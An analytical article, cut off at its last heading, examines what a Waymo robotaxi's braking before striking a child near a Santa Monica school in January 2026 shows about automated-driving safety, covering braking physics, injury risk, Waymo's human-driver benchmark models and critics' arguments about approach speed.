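# What a Self-Driving Car's Reaction in a Near-Unavoidable Crash Shows About Its Overall Safety

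## What is a near-unavoidable crash, and what is claimed from one?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do all of a car's driving while the system is on, with no human standing by to take over at once. Waymo, for example, runs driverless taxis that use an ADS in several American cities. Like a human driver, an ADS sometimes meets an emergency that leaves very little time to react, such as a child running out from between two cars or an oncoming van crossing the centre line a few metres ahead. A near-unavoidable crash is an event in which even a fast, correct reaction can at best barely prevent contact or make it less severe.

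People who build or admire self-driving cars often cite a good reaction in such an emergency as evidence that the car is safe. Critics reply that quick reactions are only one part of safe driving, and that a more careful driver might not have needed them. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, giving both sides a concrete case to argue over.

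### The Santa Monica collision

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the federal agency that investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account of 3 March, sets out the facts known at the time.

At about 8:30 in the morning the car, a 2024 Jaguar I-Pace, had just let out a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school, on Pearl Street. Now empty, it turned left onto 24th Street and drove north. Five vehicles were queued in the southbound lane for the same junction. A 9-year-old girl got out of the right rear door of the fifth vehicle, moved towards its front and quickly crossed the road through the gap between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked, struck her near its front-right headlight and stopped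 almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the east kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need medical transport. A Waymo remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the side of the road.

The day was clear and the road was dry. The collision happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet (12 metres) past the end of a stretch with a 15 mph limit. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in 1.6 seconds. Whether 17 mph was too fast for that street at that hour is a separate dispute.

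Other accounts describe the scene differently. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and can press for recalls, opened an investigation on 28 January. Its opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), says that the child ran from behind a "double parked SUV", and that other children, a crossing guard and several more double-parked vehicles were nearby. Waymo's blog post from the same day, *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, describes the SUV as "tall" and "stopped". Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, available in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), places the SUV in the opposing lane, where other vehicles had also stopped. That fits the NTSB's description of a queue better than it fits double parking. The NTSB's description deserves the most weight because it also had video from a school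 surveillance camera and from the car, and five more weeks to study it. The difference has some bearing on blame, because a car double-parked outside a school at drop-off time is a fairly strong warning that a child may climb out, whereas a queue at a stop sign is ordinary traffic, even though a child did climb out of a vehicle in this one.

The speed at impact is less well supported than the 17 mph, which the NTSB confirmed. The NTSB gave no speed at impact, and the "under 6 mph" figure comes from Waymo. Platform Aeronaut's copy of the crash report lists 6 mph, but Waymo wrote that report too, so it isn't independent evidence.

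As of early December 2026, neither the NTSB nor NHTSA appears to have published a conclusion about the collision. In their preliminary account, the NTSB's investigators assigned no cause and wrote that every aspect remained under investigation. NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, updated on 20 April 2026, still listed Santa Monica as ongoing. NHTSA's investigation, PE26001, is a preliminary evaluation of whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near a school at drop-off time, and of what it did after the impact. A Reuters report of 9 November, published in Claims Journal as *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), mentions this investigation but gives no outcome.

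Records exist that could settle most of the factual questions. According to Waymo's reply, which restates the regulator's questions, NHTSA asked for video from the 30 seconds before contact, the car's speed and acceleration, the paths it was planning and the movements it was predicting for the people around it. NHTSA also asked how Waymo's cars recognise school zones and groups of children. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA who now heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, argued in Axios' *Robot vs. human* that Waymo should release the video, including footage of what the child was doing before she emerged.

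### What Waymo claimed

Waymo wrote in its post of 28 January that the car detected the child "as soon as they began to emerge" and braked hard, slowing from approximately 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", "a fully attentive human driver in this same situation would have made contact" at approximately 14 mph. Waymo called the reduction in impact speed and severity "a demonstration of the material safety benefit of the Waymo Driver", its name for the ADS. The post ends by claiming more broadly that the event "demonstrates the critical value of our safety systems".

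The model is a computer simulation of a human driver, apparently the one Waymo presented in a 2022 post. What the claim means depends a good deal on what sort of driver the model simulates, but a few terms are useful first for explaining the claim's wording.

A conflict is a situation in which two road users will collide unless at least one of them changes speed or direction. The initiator is the road user whose surprising action starts the conflict, and the responder is the one who must react. On 24th Street in Santa Monica, the child was the initiator and the Waymo was the responder. These terms describe the order of events, not who was at fault. A driver who goes too fast past a row of school-run cars is still the responder when a child steps out. An evasive manoeuvre is urgent braking, swerving or both to avoid a collision or reduce its force. The only manoeuvre on record in the Santa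 Monica conflict is braking.

Waymo's sentences can be read as making three claims, each much broader than the last. The narrowest is that the car reacted well as the responder in this one conflict, hitting the child at a lower speed than an attentive human driver would have. Checking this requires the speeds, the moment when the child became visible, and a defensible model of the human driver. A broader claim is that the ADS reacts well in emergencies generally, including those involving cyclists, oncoming cars, rain, darkness, motorway speeds, and conflicts in which swerving is better than braking. One hard stop on a dry street in daylight tests very few of these conditions. The broadest claim is that the ADS is safer overall than human drivers. Overall safety is usually measured by the crash rate, which is the number of crashes of a stated severity divided by the miles driven.

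The comparison of 6 with 14 mph supports only the claim about this one event. "The material safety benefit of the Waymo Driver" can mean the benefit in this event, and the evidence supports that claim if the company's numbers are right. But most readers will take the phrase as a claim about the system as a whole, and the closing sentence about "the critical value of our safety systems" encourages that reading.

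One of these claims can be true and another false in practice, because a crash rate depends on how often a driver gets into conflicts and on how the driver responds to them. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in automated vehicle safety, gave Axios an example from human driving. Young drivers have quicker reflexes than old drivers, but old drivers have much better safety records. If safety depended mostly on reaction, young drivers would have the better records.

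A self-driving car can also be the initiator. Waymo recalled over 3,000 cars in December 2025 because they could pass school buses with flashing red lights or extended stop arms. According to Claims Journal, the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 such violations. In one, a driverless car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, so the car created the danger and the student had to react. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further query into 2,895 vehicles, because most of the incidents it had on file happened after the date Waymo said its software fix was complete. The car that braked promptly in Santa Monica ran the same fifth-generation ADS that was recalled. The violations don't count against that braking, but they do mean that braking alone can't show whether a child is safe near these cars.

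Some injuries involve no last-moment emergency like the one in Santa Monica. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, a Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out in November 2025, and stayed there until emergency crews lifted the car. Waymo said the teenager had opened the door at 35 mph and tried to leave before the car had stopped. The foot injury was "moderate", so on paper the outcome was worse than in Santa Monica. The incident counts toward a crash rate or an injury rate, depending on how they are defined, but detecting pedestrians quickly would not have prevented it.

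### How a fraction of a second becomes 8 mph

The claim about the single event can at least be put into numbers. Suppose that a car is travelling at speed v₀ when a pedestrian comes into view at distance D ahead. For a delay t the car carries on at its old speed, while the driver or the ADS perceives the danger and the brakes take hold. After that it slows at a constant deceleration a. The speed at contact, v, then follows from the ordinary physics of braking:

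v² = v₀² − 2a(D − v₀t)

The part in brackets is the distance left for braking after the delay. If the right-hand side is zero or less, the car stops in time to avoid contact.

Waymo published neither the delay nor the distance, so D and t are unknown for Santa Monica, but they aren't needed to compare two drivers who start from the same speed and place. If both brake at 8 m/s², an assumed value for hard braking on a dry road, slowing from 17 mph (7.6 metres per second) to 6 mph takes 3.16 metres, and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.16 metres. The modelled human would therefore have started braking 2 metres further along the road than the Waymo car. A car at 17 mph covers 2 metres in 0.26 seconds, so a delay of about a quarter of a second would account for the whole difference between 6 and 14 mph.

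The result depends somewhat on the braking that one assumes:

| Assumed deceleration | Braking distance, 17 to 6 mph | Braking distance, 17 to 14 mph | Extra delay of the modelled human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 4.21 m | 1.55 m | 0.35 s |
| 8 m/s² | 3.16 m | 1.16 m | 0.26 s |
| 10 m/s² | 2.53 m | 0.93 m | 0.21 s |

So short a delay has a large effect because the formula uses the square of the speed. Each metre of braking removes the same amount of v², and therefore of the car's energy of motion, so the speed falls by more when the car is already slow. The first 1.16 metres of braking took the speed from 17 to 14 mph, and the next 2 metres took it from 14 to 6. Another 45 centimetres, which the car covers in six hundredths of a second at 17 mph, would have brought it to a halt. On these assumptions, a reaction quicker by about that much would have prevented contact, and one slower by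 a quarter of a second would have left most of the speed in place, so the collision closely fits the definition of a near-unavoidable crash. The large effect of small differences in delay makes such events look impressive, but it also makes any estimate of what somebody else would have done sensitive to small errors in the assumed delay.

The difference in contact speed could also come from gentler braking. A human who started to brake at the same instant as the Waymo, but at only 2.9 m/s², would also have hit the child at 14 mph. The two contact speeds alone are therefore not enough to determine whether the modelled human braked later, more gently, or both.

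The formula counts the moment that real brakes take to build up force as part of the delay. More seriously, it treats the point of contact as fixed, although the child was moving. She came from the car's left, and the car struck her near its right headlight, so she had already crossed most of its width. A car that braked a quarter of a second later would have reached the same spot on the road nearly two tenths of a second sooner. A running child covers about half a metre in that time, so the car would have struck her nearer the middle of its front. With other timings, a pedestrian may clear the car or run into its side.

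The NTSB's account allows a rough check on Waymo's figure. Its investigators wrote that the car kept braking after impact and came to rest "almost immediately". Braking at 8 m/s², a car stops from 6 mph within half a metre and a third of a second. From 14 mph, it needs about two and a half metres and more than three quarters of a second. The description fits the lower speed better, but it is less reliable than a measurement, which the car's own data should provide.

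The car's speed before the emergency matters as much as the delay. By the same formula, braking from 17 to 6 mph reduced the square of the car's speed by 17² − 6² = 253. At 15 mph the square is only 225, so with the same delay and braking the car would have stopped short of the child, whatever deceleration one assumes. At the posted limit of 25 mph, it would still have been doing at least 19 mph at contact. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many human drivers in school zones, and that the collision "would have been a lot more severe at a higher speed". His point is in Waymo's favour, but it concerns how the car was driving before the child appeared. The comparison with the modelled human leaves out that earlier driving, because it puts both drivers in "this same situation", and so presumably at 17 mph.

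### Why the impact speed matters to the child

Waymo presented a lower contact speed as a benefit in itself, and for a pedestrian it is. A car is so much heavier than a child that the collision barely slows it. The child's body accelerates to nearly the car's speed within a small fraction of a second, then usually hits the ground. The energy involved grows with the square of the speed, so an impact at 14 mph has about 5.4 times the energy of one at 6 mph.

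Injury researchers express the consequence as a risk curve. They collect crashes in which they can estimate the impact speed, note how badly each pedestrian was hurt, and fit a curve that gives the probability p of an injury of some stated severity at impact speed v. A common choice is the logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁v))

Here b₀ and b₁ are numbers that the researchers estimate from the crashes. The curve is a stretched S, nearly flat at walking pace, steep in the middle, and flat again at speeds where almost everyone suffers the injury. Each extra mile per hour multiplies the odds of injury, p/(1 − p), by the same factor. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of a serious injury triple over the 8 mph between Waymo's two figures. A risk of 2 per cent at 6 mph would then rise to nearly 6 per cent at 14 mph. That is almost three times the risk, or about four extra serious injuries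 in every hundred such collisions.

Both speeds lie on the low, flat part of the curve for risk of death, so the slower impact mainly reduces a child's chance of fractures and head injuries. The size of that reduction is hard to estimate for a 9-year-old, because the curves vary with the pedestrian's age and the vehicle's shape, and researchers have often fitted them to adults. The front of a car that hits an adult in the legs will hit a child higher up, at the hip or chest.

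The girl's recovery cannot settle the comparison either. She walked to the kerb, and Santa Monica police told Axios that first responders who evaluated her reported no injuries. We would expect that after a blow at 6 mph, but many people hit by a car at 14 mph also get up and walk away. The benefit Waymo claimed is the difference between two risks, and the larger risk is from a collision that happened only in a simulation, in which Waymo specified the driver.

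## Which human driver is the car compared with?

No human driver encountered the child on 24th Street, so Waymo got its figure of 14 mph from a counterfactual simulation, which replays an event with one thing changed. Engineers keep the road, the other person's movements and the car's approach as they were. When the conflict begins, they give control of the car to a reference driver, which is a model of a human driver. The gap between 6 and 14 mph therefore depends on when the engineers set that driver to react and how hard they set it to brake.

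Waymo's reference driver at the time was apparently NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Waymo acknowledged in *Benchmarking AV Safety*, the 2022 post that presented NIEON to the public, that a driver this consistently attentive "simply does not exist in the human population". Real drivers look at mirrors, phones and passengers. A car that reacts better than NIEON therefore reacts better than people at their most alert, which is a higher standard than usual human driving.

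### How NIEON reacts

Older research often used a fixed reaction time for drivers, such as 1.25 seconds for brake lights. But people respond faster when a situation develops faster, and on a real road it is often unclear when to start timing. The NIEON model starts timing at the first surprise, meaning the first visible evidence against what the driver expected. For example, brake lights are a surprise on an empty motorway but not on a car approaching a red signal.

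In the method Waymo's researchers published, people watch a recording and mark when the surprise begins and when the evidence becomes conclusive. The interval between the two is the ramp-up time. If a car ahead brakes, the evidence counts as conclusive when the car's image is widening by 0.05 radians per second. If a vehicle crosses the driver's path, the evidence counts as conclusive when the vehicle enters the driver's lane. If a vehicle comes out from behind an obstruction, already heading into the lane, the ramp-up time starts when it appears. A child who runs out from behind an SUV would presumably be treated the same way, with a very short ramp-up time.

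The response time then follows from a straight line:

response time = m + k × ramp-up time

The intercept m is the response time when the danger is obvious at once, and the slope k is the extra response time for each second the danger takes to become clear. Waymo's researchers fitted the line to 36 rear-end crashes and near-crashes from an American study in which volunteers drove cars equipped with cameras and sensors. They found m = 0.63 seconds and k = 0.47, which gives a response time of 1.57 seconds when the danger takes two seconds to become clear. Response time is measured until the car starts to slow, so it includes the movement of the foot and the lag of the brakes.

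Response time tends to rise with ramp-up time, but individual drivers vary widely around the line. The correlation was 0.55, so ramp-up time accounted for only about 30 per cent of the variation in response time. The researchers also checked the line against four driving-simulator experiments. In the experiment with the quickest responses, people took 1.04 seconds on average and the line predicted 0.94. In the one with the slowest, they took 3.16 seconds and the line predicted 2.36. Waymo has fitted other lines to other kinds of conflict, so 0.63 and 0.47 may not apply to a child on foot.

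The intercept also sets how strict the test is, because a lower intercept gives a human who reacts faster and is harder for the car to beat. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), which explains how Waymo uses NIEON as the standard in its programme of staged emergencies, compares changing the intercept to choosing a different percentile of human drivers.

Once NIEON responds, the simulation tries braking in a straight line, braking while swerving left, and braking while swerving right. Deceleration builds up over 0.28 seconds to 8.3 m/s², a value drawn from human crashes and near-crashes. The swerves aim for a point 4 metres to the side. The engineers discard any swerve that would leave the road or hit a kerb or sign. They also rule out swerving against the direction of a crossing vehicle that might stop in the way, because they assume people are less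 likely to try it. The simulation apparently uses the best of the remaining results. That is generous to the human, because a real driver has to choose a direction before knowing where the other vehicle will go.

With NIEON's braking, the modelled driver brakes for only 0.3 seconds before contact, slowing from 17 to 14 mph. Responding a tenth of a second sooner would have lowered the contact speed to about 11.5 mph, and responding a tenth of a second later would have raised it to nearly 16 mph.

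The people who marked Waymo's rear-end recordings worked in pairs and discussed their marks only when the two differed by 0.3 seconds or more. Errors of that size partly cancel out over many recordings, but not in a replay of a single collision. The Waymo probably reacted better than an attentive human would have from the same speed, but the size of the advantage, 8 mph, is much less certain.

### The test on sixteen fatal conflicts

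Most of the evidence that Waymo's system outperforms NIEON more generally comes from *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, a study by Scanlon, Kusano and two other Waymo researchers that the company released in 2022. The study looked at Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo was running a driverless taxi service, and began with all 107 fatal crashes there from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of the crashes from police reports, photographs and vehicle data, without knowing who would use the reconstructions or why.

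The researchers left out crashes that involved heavy vehicles, roads with limits above 45 mph or places where the layout had since changed. In each of the remaining 72 crashes, they replaced the human drivers, one at a time, with a simulated Waymo. The Waymo was the responder in 39 of these simulations. It avoided 20 of the 39 collisions without any urgent manoeuvre, for example by slowing early. In three others, another vehicle ran into it from behind and no manoeuvre would have helped. The remaining 16 called for hard braking or swerving, and the researchers ran NIEON through them too.

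| Conflicts that needed an evasive manoeuvre | Number | Avoided by the simulated Waymo | Avoided by NIEON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, cyclist and head-on | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Intersection | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| All | 16 | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |

The simulated Waymo also reduced the estimated risk of serious injury by 93 per cent compared with the original crashes, and NIEON reduced it by 84 per cent.

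The difference between 75 and 62.5 per cent is two crashes. In all six of NIEON's collisions, another vehicle turned left across its path, and in three of them NIEON had not begun to brake or swerve before impact. Scanlon and colleagues attribute the Waymo's better results mainly to its earlier responses.

The avoidance rates are very uncertain because the sample is so small. If the 16 conflicts were a random draw from a larger population, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 51 to 90 per cent for the Waymo and from about 39 to 82 per cent for NIEON. The two drivers faced the same conflicts, so it is fairer to count only those in which one avoided contact and the other did not. There were two such conflicts, and the Waymo avoided contact in both. If the drivers were equally good, that would happen by chance a quarter of the time.

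The injury estimates are stronger evidence. The Waymo had the lower risk in all six conflicts where either driver crashed, which would happen by chance only once in 64 times. But all six involved left turns, so they are nearly the same test repeated. They support the claim that this software responded sooner than NIEON to left-turning vehicles, but they are weak evidence about conflicts in general. In the conflicts most like Santa Monica, both drivers avoided every pedestrian, so the study found no difference between them.

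One of the six cases shows how much NIEON's result depends on the car it is compared with. NIEON takes over at the Waymo's speed, which here was the posted limit. The human in the original crash had been driving slightly slower. NIEON could not slow down in time and had a higher injury risk than that driver.

SAE International, an engineering society, published the comparison in April 2026. The abstract of Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) gives the same sixteen conflicts and percentages, so the publication apparently doesn't cover newer software or more crashes despite its newer date.

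### A driver that changes its mind

NIEON reacts once and then carries its manoeuvre through, whereas Waymo's newer reference driver, ReD, can revise its plan as a conflict unfolds. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature Communications* months after the Santa Monica collision, describes how ReD works. Active inference is a theory from neuroscience that living things act to keep what they observe close to what they expect and prefer. A driver, for instance, expects and prefers to keep moving, stay in lane and not crash.

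The simulation works in steps of a fifth of a second. The modelled driver has to infer another vehicle's distance and speed from the size of the vehicle's image and how quickly that image grows, an effect psychologists call looming. The driver does not notice growth slower than 0.00215 radians per second. For a car 1.72 metres wide and 60 metres ahead, this means the driver cannot detect a closing speed below about 10 mph. At 20 metres, the limit falls to about 1 mph.

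The simulation then generates 75 predictions of what the other vehicle might do over the next six seconds, favouring those in which it follows the rules by staying in its lane or giving way. Without that bias, the modelled driver would brake for every oncoming car that could physically swerve into it. Once the other vehicle has visibly broken a rule, the simulation drops the bias, and its predictions range over everything the vehicle could do.

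The modelled driver keeps to its plan until enough surprise has built up. At each step the simulation measures how far the expected result of the current plan falls short of the best possible one, and adds this shortfall ε to a running total E:

Eₜ = Eₜ₋₁ + λεₜ

When E reaches 1, the modelled driver looks for a new plan. The simulation tries 100 combinations of braking, accelerating and steering, keeps the best tenth, tries 100 more like those, and continues for ten rounds. Plans lose the most points for a collision, especially a fast one, and fewer for leaving the lane, losing speed or braking harshly. Moving the foot between pedals takes another 0.2 seconds. In one run with a braking car ahead, the modelled driver took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, 0.6 seconds to accumulate enough surprise and 0.2 seconds to move its foot, a total of 1.4 seconds.

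### How well ReD matches people

Schumann and colleagues compared the model with human data in three kinds of conflict. In the first, a car ahead brakes suddenly. Across 896 simulations, ReD's response time grew with the gap between the cars, much as earlier studies had found in people. The response time levelled off at about one second for gaps of 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, but the human data do not cover the shortest gaps.

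The second conflict came from a simulator experiment in Leeds, which Johnson, Engström and colleagues (2025) report in *Looking for an out*. An oncoming car steered into the participant's lane at a steep, medium or shallow angle, and 21 or 22 people faced each version. Most people escaped in the steep version by steering towards the opposite lane, and in the shallow version by steering towards the shoulder. In the medium version, where the other car's path was hardest to predict, most people crashed. ReD crashed in 82.3 per cent of its medium runs and 6.3 per cent of its shallow ones. Its median response times were generally close to the human ones, but in the shallow version it steered at least half a second later than people.

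The people in Leeds took between 3.5 and 4.5 seconds to respond after the other car began to turn in. Judged against a fixed reaction time, they would seem inattentive. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026), a separate study based on simulator and road data, describes the same behaviour as a pattern of stimulus, wait and response. Waiting can make sense because the oncoming driver may correct the mistake, in which case an early swerve could cause the crash.

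In the third conflict, another vehicle turned right at a junction into the path of a driver who had priority. The human data came from an experiment in Canada, with 26 people in each of two versions. Like the people, ReD avoided most collisions when the other vehicle started from a standstill, and often crashed when it rolled through without stopping. ReD's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the human ones. This is the best evidence for the model, because the researchers had tuned 13 of its settings by hand to match people in the first two conflicts and did not change them for the third.

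Of those settings, the rate λ at which surprise builds up and the penalty for a collision matter far more than the others. Moderate changes to λ can shift response times a great deal, in some cases by seconds. So ReD's strictness can be adjusted too, though the adjustment is harder to see than a change in NIEON's intercept.

A driver model that reproduces human behaviour more closely can be easier for a self-driving car to outperform. The researchers tuned ReD to match what people did, including their crashes. When they had it evaluate ten times as many plans, it crashed in 51.6 per cent of the medium incursions instead of 82.3 per cent. Most of the people it was tuned to match, who were participants in experiments, hit the oncoming car in the medium incursion. Waymo describes ReD as a "careful, competent human driver benchmark", but its fit to the participants' behaviour does not show that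 they were careful and competent. They may well have been, in which case the conflict was close to unavoidable for a human.

### What ReD leaves out for a child stepping into the road

All three conflicts were between vehicles. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that looming describes only objects straight ahead that are getting closer, and that the model needs further variables for sideways motion, such as that of a pedestrian entering the road. They also write that more work is needed on road users hidden behind obstructions. The child in Santa Monica was hidden behind a Chevrolet Suburban and then crossed from the side.

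Precision is also a problem. Median agreement within 0.2 seconds, the length of one simulation step, is good for a model of human behaviour. But in the Santa Monica conflict, braking one step sooner would have cut the modelled human's contact speed from 14 mph to 8 or 9. A version of ReD for pedestrians would need finer steps and a closer fit before it could help much in judging a difference of 8 mph in a single collision.

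When the modelled driver reacts also depends on which rules it expects a child to keep. The researchers wrote these expectations separately for each kind of conflict. For a pedestrian, the natural choice is to expect people to stay off the road when a car is coming. A driver passing a school at 8:30 in the morning may trust children less, and would then react sooner. Someone has to decide how much less the modelled driver should trust them, and nothing in the three experiments helps with that decision.

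Waymo's announcement also goes further than the paper in claiming that ReD "can model proactive avoidance", showing how a competent driver avoids conflicts by anticipating risks. Engadget's *Waymo made a virtual human driver to improve its robotaxis* repeated the claim. Such a model would fill the largest gap in NIEON, which has no approach speed of its own. The published experiments, however, test how the modelled driver responds after another vehicle has done something dangerous.

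The claim has some basis. ReD favors keeping enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes hard, and it gives some weight to gaining information, such as a better view. Removing that weight made little difference in the three main conflicts but mattered in a supplementary simulation with a restricted view. ReD also builds on an earlier model of routine driving, from Engström and colleagues' *Resolving uncertainty on the fly* (2024), which dealt with driving past objects that block the view. The framework can therefore represent anticipation, but it lacks a comparison with how fast careful people actually drive past a line of cars outside a school. Without that comparison, we can't use it to judge whether 17 mph was too fast.

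### Four human standards and their verdicts

One could also compare the car with human drivers whom NIEON and ReD don't represent. *Better Than Whom?* (2026), an article in the newsletter Changing Lanes by an advocate of driving automation with no stake in Waymo, shows that the choice of driver can reverse the conclusion about the Santa Monica crash.

| Standard | Driver it describes | Verdict on the Santa Monica collision |
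|---|---|---|
| Average driver | The whole driving population, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone | Probably favourable, since many would have braked later or not at all |
| Attentive driver | Sober and watching the road, but travelling at the car's own speed | Favourable, if Waymo's 14 mph is roughly right |
| Careful and competent driver | Attentive, and also slows down for visible signs of risk | Unfavourable if such a driver would have been going clearly slower than 17 mph |
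| Professional driver | Someone who carries passengers for a living and answers to the norms of the trade | Unfavourable on the same condition, with a stronger duty to explain the speed |

"The average driver" is an ambiguous standard. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish an average response to a conflict from an average crash rate. A driver who always responded with average skill would probably crash much less often than the average person, because real people are sometimes drunk or distracted, which causes a large share of crashes. A company that claims to beat "the average driver" should therefore specify which average it means.

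Philip Koopman prefers to compare the car with a "careful and competent driver", a phrase that some regulators also use. By this standard, the car's reaction matters less than whether it should already have slowed down. If an ordinary attentive human, with NIEON's braking and the same response time that led to contact at 14 mph, had been driving at 13 mph instead of 17, they would have stopped before reaching the child and so done better than the Waymo. This holds for any response time of half a second or more.

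Changing Lanes leans towards holding robotaxis to the professional standard, since they carry paying passengers, but takes the objections seriously. Two good bus drivers may pass the same school at different speeds, and nobody would call either wrong. An engineer has to specify the car's caution in advance, and if investigators define reasonable caution only after a crash, they can always conclude that the car should have been more cautious. The article replies that the hindsight objection is weak in the Santa Monica case, because the school, the hour, the crossing guard and the children were all apparent at the time. The article also lists double-parked vehicles, which the NTSB's description of a queue calls into question, but its reply holds without them.

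Another objection is that explanations given after each crash could gradually become rules that lead operators to avoid busy streets altogether. Also, if regulators hold back a car that is safer than the average driver, drunk or exhausted people will drive some of the trips it would have made. The article responds that this reasoning would justify any system safer than the average driver, however it behaved around children. That is right, but delay would still leave some trips to dangerous drivers. The article proposes fixed requirements for obvious places, such as school zones during operating hours. Elsewhere, companies would disclose what the car perceived and did, and regulators would commit in advance not to treat every bad outcome as proof of fault. This seems the most workable option because engineers can design a car to meet a specific rule about school zones more easily than a general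 requirement to be "reasonable".

### Waymo as the author of its own benchmark

Waymo chose the reference driver, set its response time and ran the simulation that gave 14 mph. The Chandler comparison had four authors, all of whom worked for Waymo. The ReD paper had seven, four from Waymo and three from Delft University of Technology, which received Waymo funding for part of the research. The paper discloses these ties and two patent applications that may cover the techniques.

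Koopman's objection, as Changing Lanes reports it, is more to the choice of driver than to the arithmetic. *A Quantitative Method to Determine What Collisions Are Reasonably Foreseeable and Preventable* (2023), which looks at other driver models, reports that the estimated chance that a skilled, attentive human could prevent a collision "strongly depends on the chosen human driver model". It suggests testing real people in the same situations in a driving simulator and tuning the model to match them. For Santa Monica, that would mean having a few dozen drivers travel down the same simulated street at the same speed, with a child running out from the same place.

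Waymo's main answer is that its methods are open to scrutiny. Its 2022 post described the response-time model and the Chandler comparison as peer reviewed. ReD went through review at Nature Communications, which has made the reviewers' reports available. Waymo has released research code for ReD under a licence that allows non-commercial use, including benchmarking in research publications. It also quotes Karl Friston, the neuroscientist who created active inference, calling the work "a tour de force". His praise concerns the technical modelling, not how high Waymo sets the benchmark.

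These are strengths, and few companies publish as much about how they judge their own cars. But peer reviewers assess a method, not each use of it, and Waymo's post did not give the settings for the Santa Monica calculation. The released code doesn't supply those settings, because it is for ReD and the January figure apparently came from NIEON. To repeat the calculation, an outsider would need the car's recording, the moment the surprise began, and the intercept. Missy Cummings's call for Waymo to release the video matters because the video would show when the child came into view. NHTSA, which has asked for the video and the driving data, could run the comparison itself, assuming a quicker human driver or a slower approach.

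## Would a careful driver have met the emergency at all?

The NIEON model starts from whatever speed the ADS had chosen, so Waymo's comparison of 6 mph with 14 mph cannot show whether 17 mph was a sensible speed for that street. Philip Koopman considers this the main fault in Waymo's claim. About a week after the collision, he argued in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* (2026) that a careful and competent driver would have been driving differently before the child appeared.

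### Koopman's argument

Good drivers slow down or leave more room when they see signs of risk, before any conflict exists. For example, they might slow down near a school at drop-off time, even though nobody has stepped into the road. A simulation that begins when a child comes into view can't test this contextual caution, because by then the ADS has already made its most important choice, which is how fast to approach.

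Comparing an ADS with a human driving at the same speed can make even a reckless car look safe. Suppose an ADS drove past the school at 35 mph. It would still brake sooner than an attentive human at that speed, so its maker could report a lower impact speed and call the difference a safety benefit. The maker could also truthfully say that the crash was unavoidable, because no driver could have stopped from 35 mph. Whether a crash was avoidable depends on how far back one starts, and companies tend to start at the last moment. Koopman points out that both Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, described their conflicts as arising "suddenly", but a pedestrian coming out from behind an SUV almost always appears suddenly. Koopman considers a child appearing among stopped vehicles near a school a normal part of dropoff.

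Koopman accepts that models such as NIEON are useful for measuring reactions, but objects to using them as proof that a driver was not negligent. NHTSA seems to share the concern, given its question about "appropriate caution". According to NHTSA's opening notice, investigators also expect to examine how the cars are meant to behave in school zones "and neighboring areas", which would include the place where the car hit the child, just beyond the 15 mph stretch.

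Two details of Koopman's case are weaker than the rest. Koopman assumed that the car had not adapted to its surroundings, because Waymo would have mentioned it, and contrasted a careful human with a robot that drives "obliviously" at the speed limit. The NTSB later put the car's speed at 17 mph, below the 25 mph limit, but this doesn't show that the car was being cautious. If each queued vehicle took up about 7 metres, the gap the child ran through was roughly 30 metres from the junction where the car had just turned, and a car accelerating gently out of the turn would have reached about 17 mph by then.

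Koopman also told Axios that a careful driver might have taken a different route. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, so avoiding the school would have meant refusing the trip or letting the passenger out farther away.

### The Zoox car and the opening door

Koopman's other case happened six days earlier. On 17 January 2026, a robotaxi run by Amazon-owned Zoox hit the driver's door of a parked 1977 Cadillac on 15th Street in San Francisco. Zoox told Mission Local (2026), a San Francisco news site, that the Cadillac's driver had suddenly opened the door into the robotaxi's path. The company said its car identified the door and tried to avoid it, "but contact was unavoidable".

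The driver, a street-outreach worker, hurt his hand, though Zoox said its car did not strike him. SFist's *Man claims self driving Zoox smashed his hand* (2026) reports a different account from his manager, who said the man was closing the door, with his hand on it, when the robotaxi hit the door. If so, the door had already been open for a while and the robotaxi should have had time to go round it. Zoox said it would show its video to regulators but not to the public, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

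Even if Zoox's account is accurate, Koopman would want to know what the Zoox car could have seen beforehand. If someone has just parked on a busy shopping street, or is still sitting in a parked car, a careful driver may expect the door to open, and so slow down or move left within the lane.

The damage gives a small reason to look at the car's position. Mission Local reported cracked glass in the robotaxi's sliding side doors and a long scrape along the bottom. That suggests the Cadillac's door made contact with the robotaxi's side more than its front. If so, harder braking would have helped little, while another half metre of room might have prevented contact. A simulation that started when the door began to move would treat the gap between the vehicles as fixed, just as the Santa Monica comparison treats 17 mph as fixed.

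Several Mission Local readers pointed out that California law forbids opening a car door into traffic unless it is safe. The law is relevant to who was to blame, but cyclists who know the law still ride well clear of parked cars.

### What a lower approach speed would have changed

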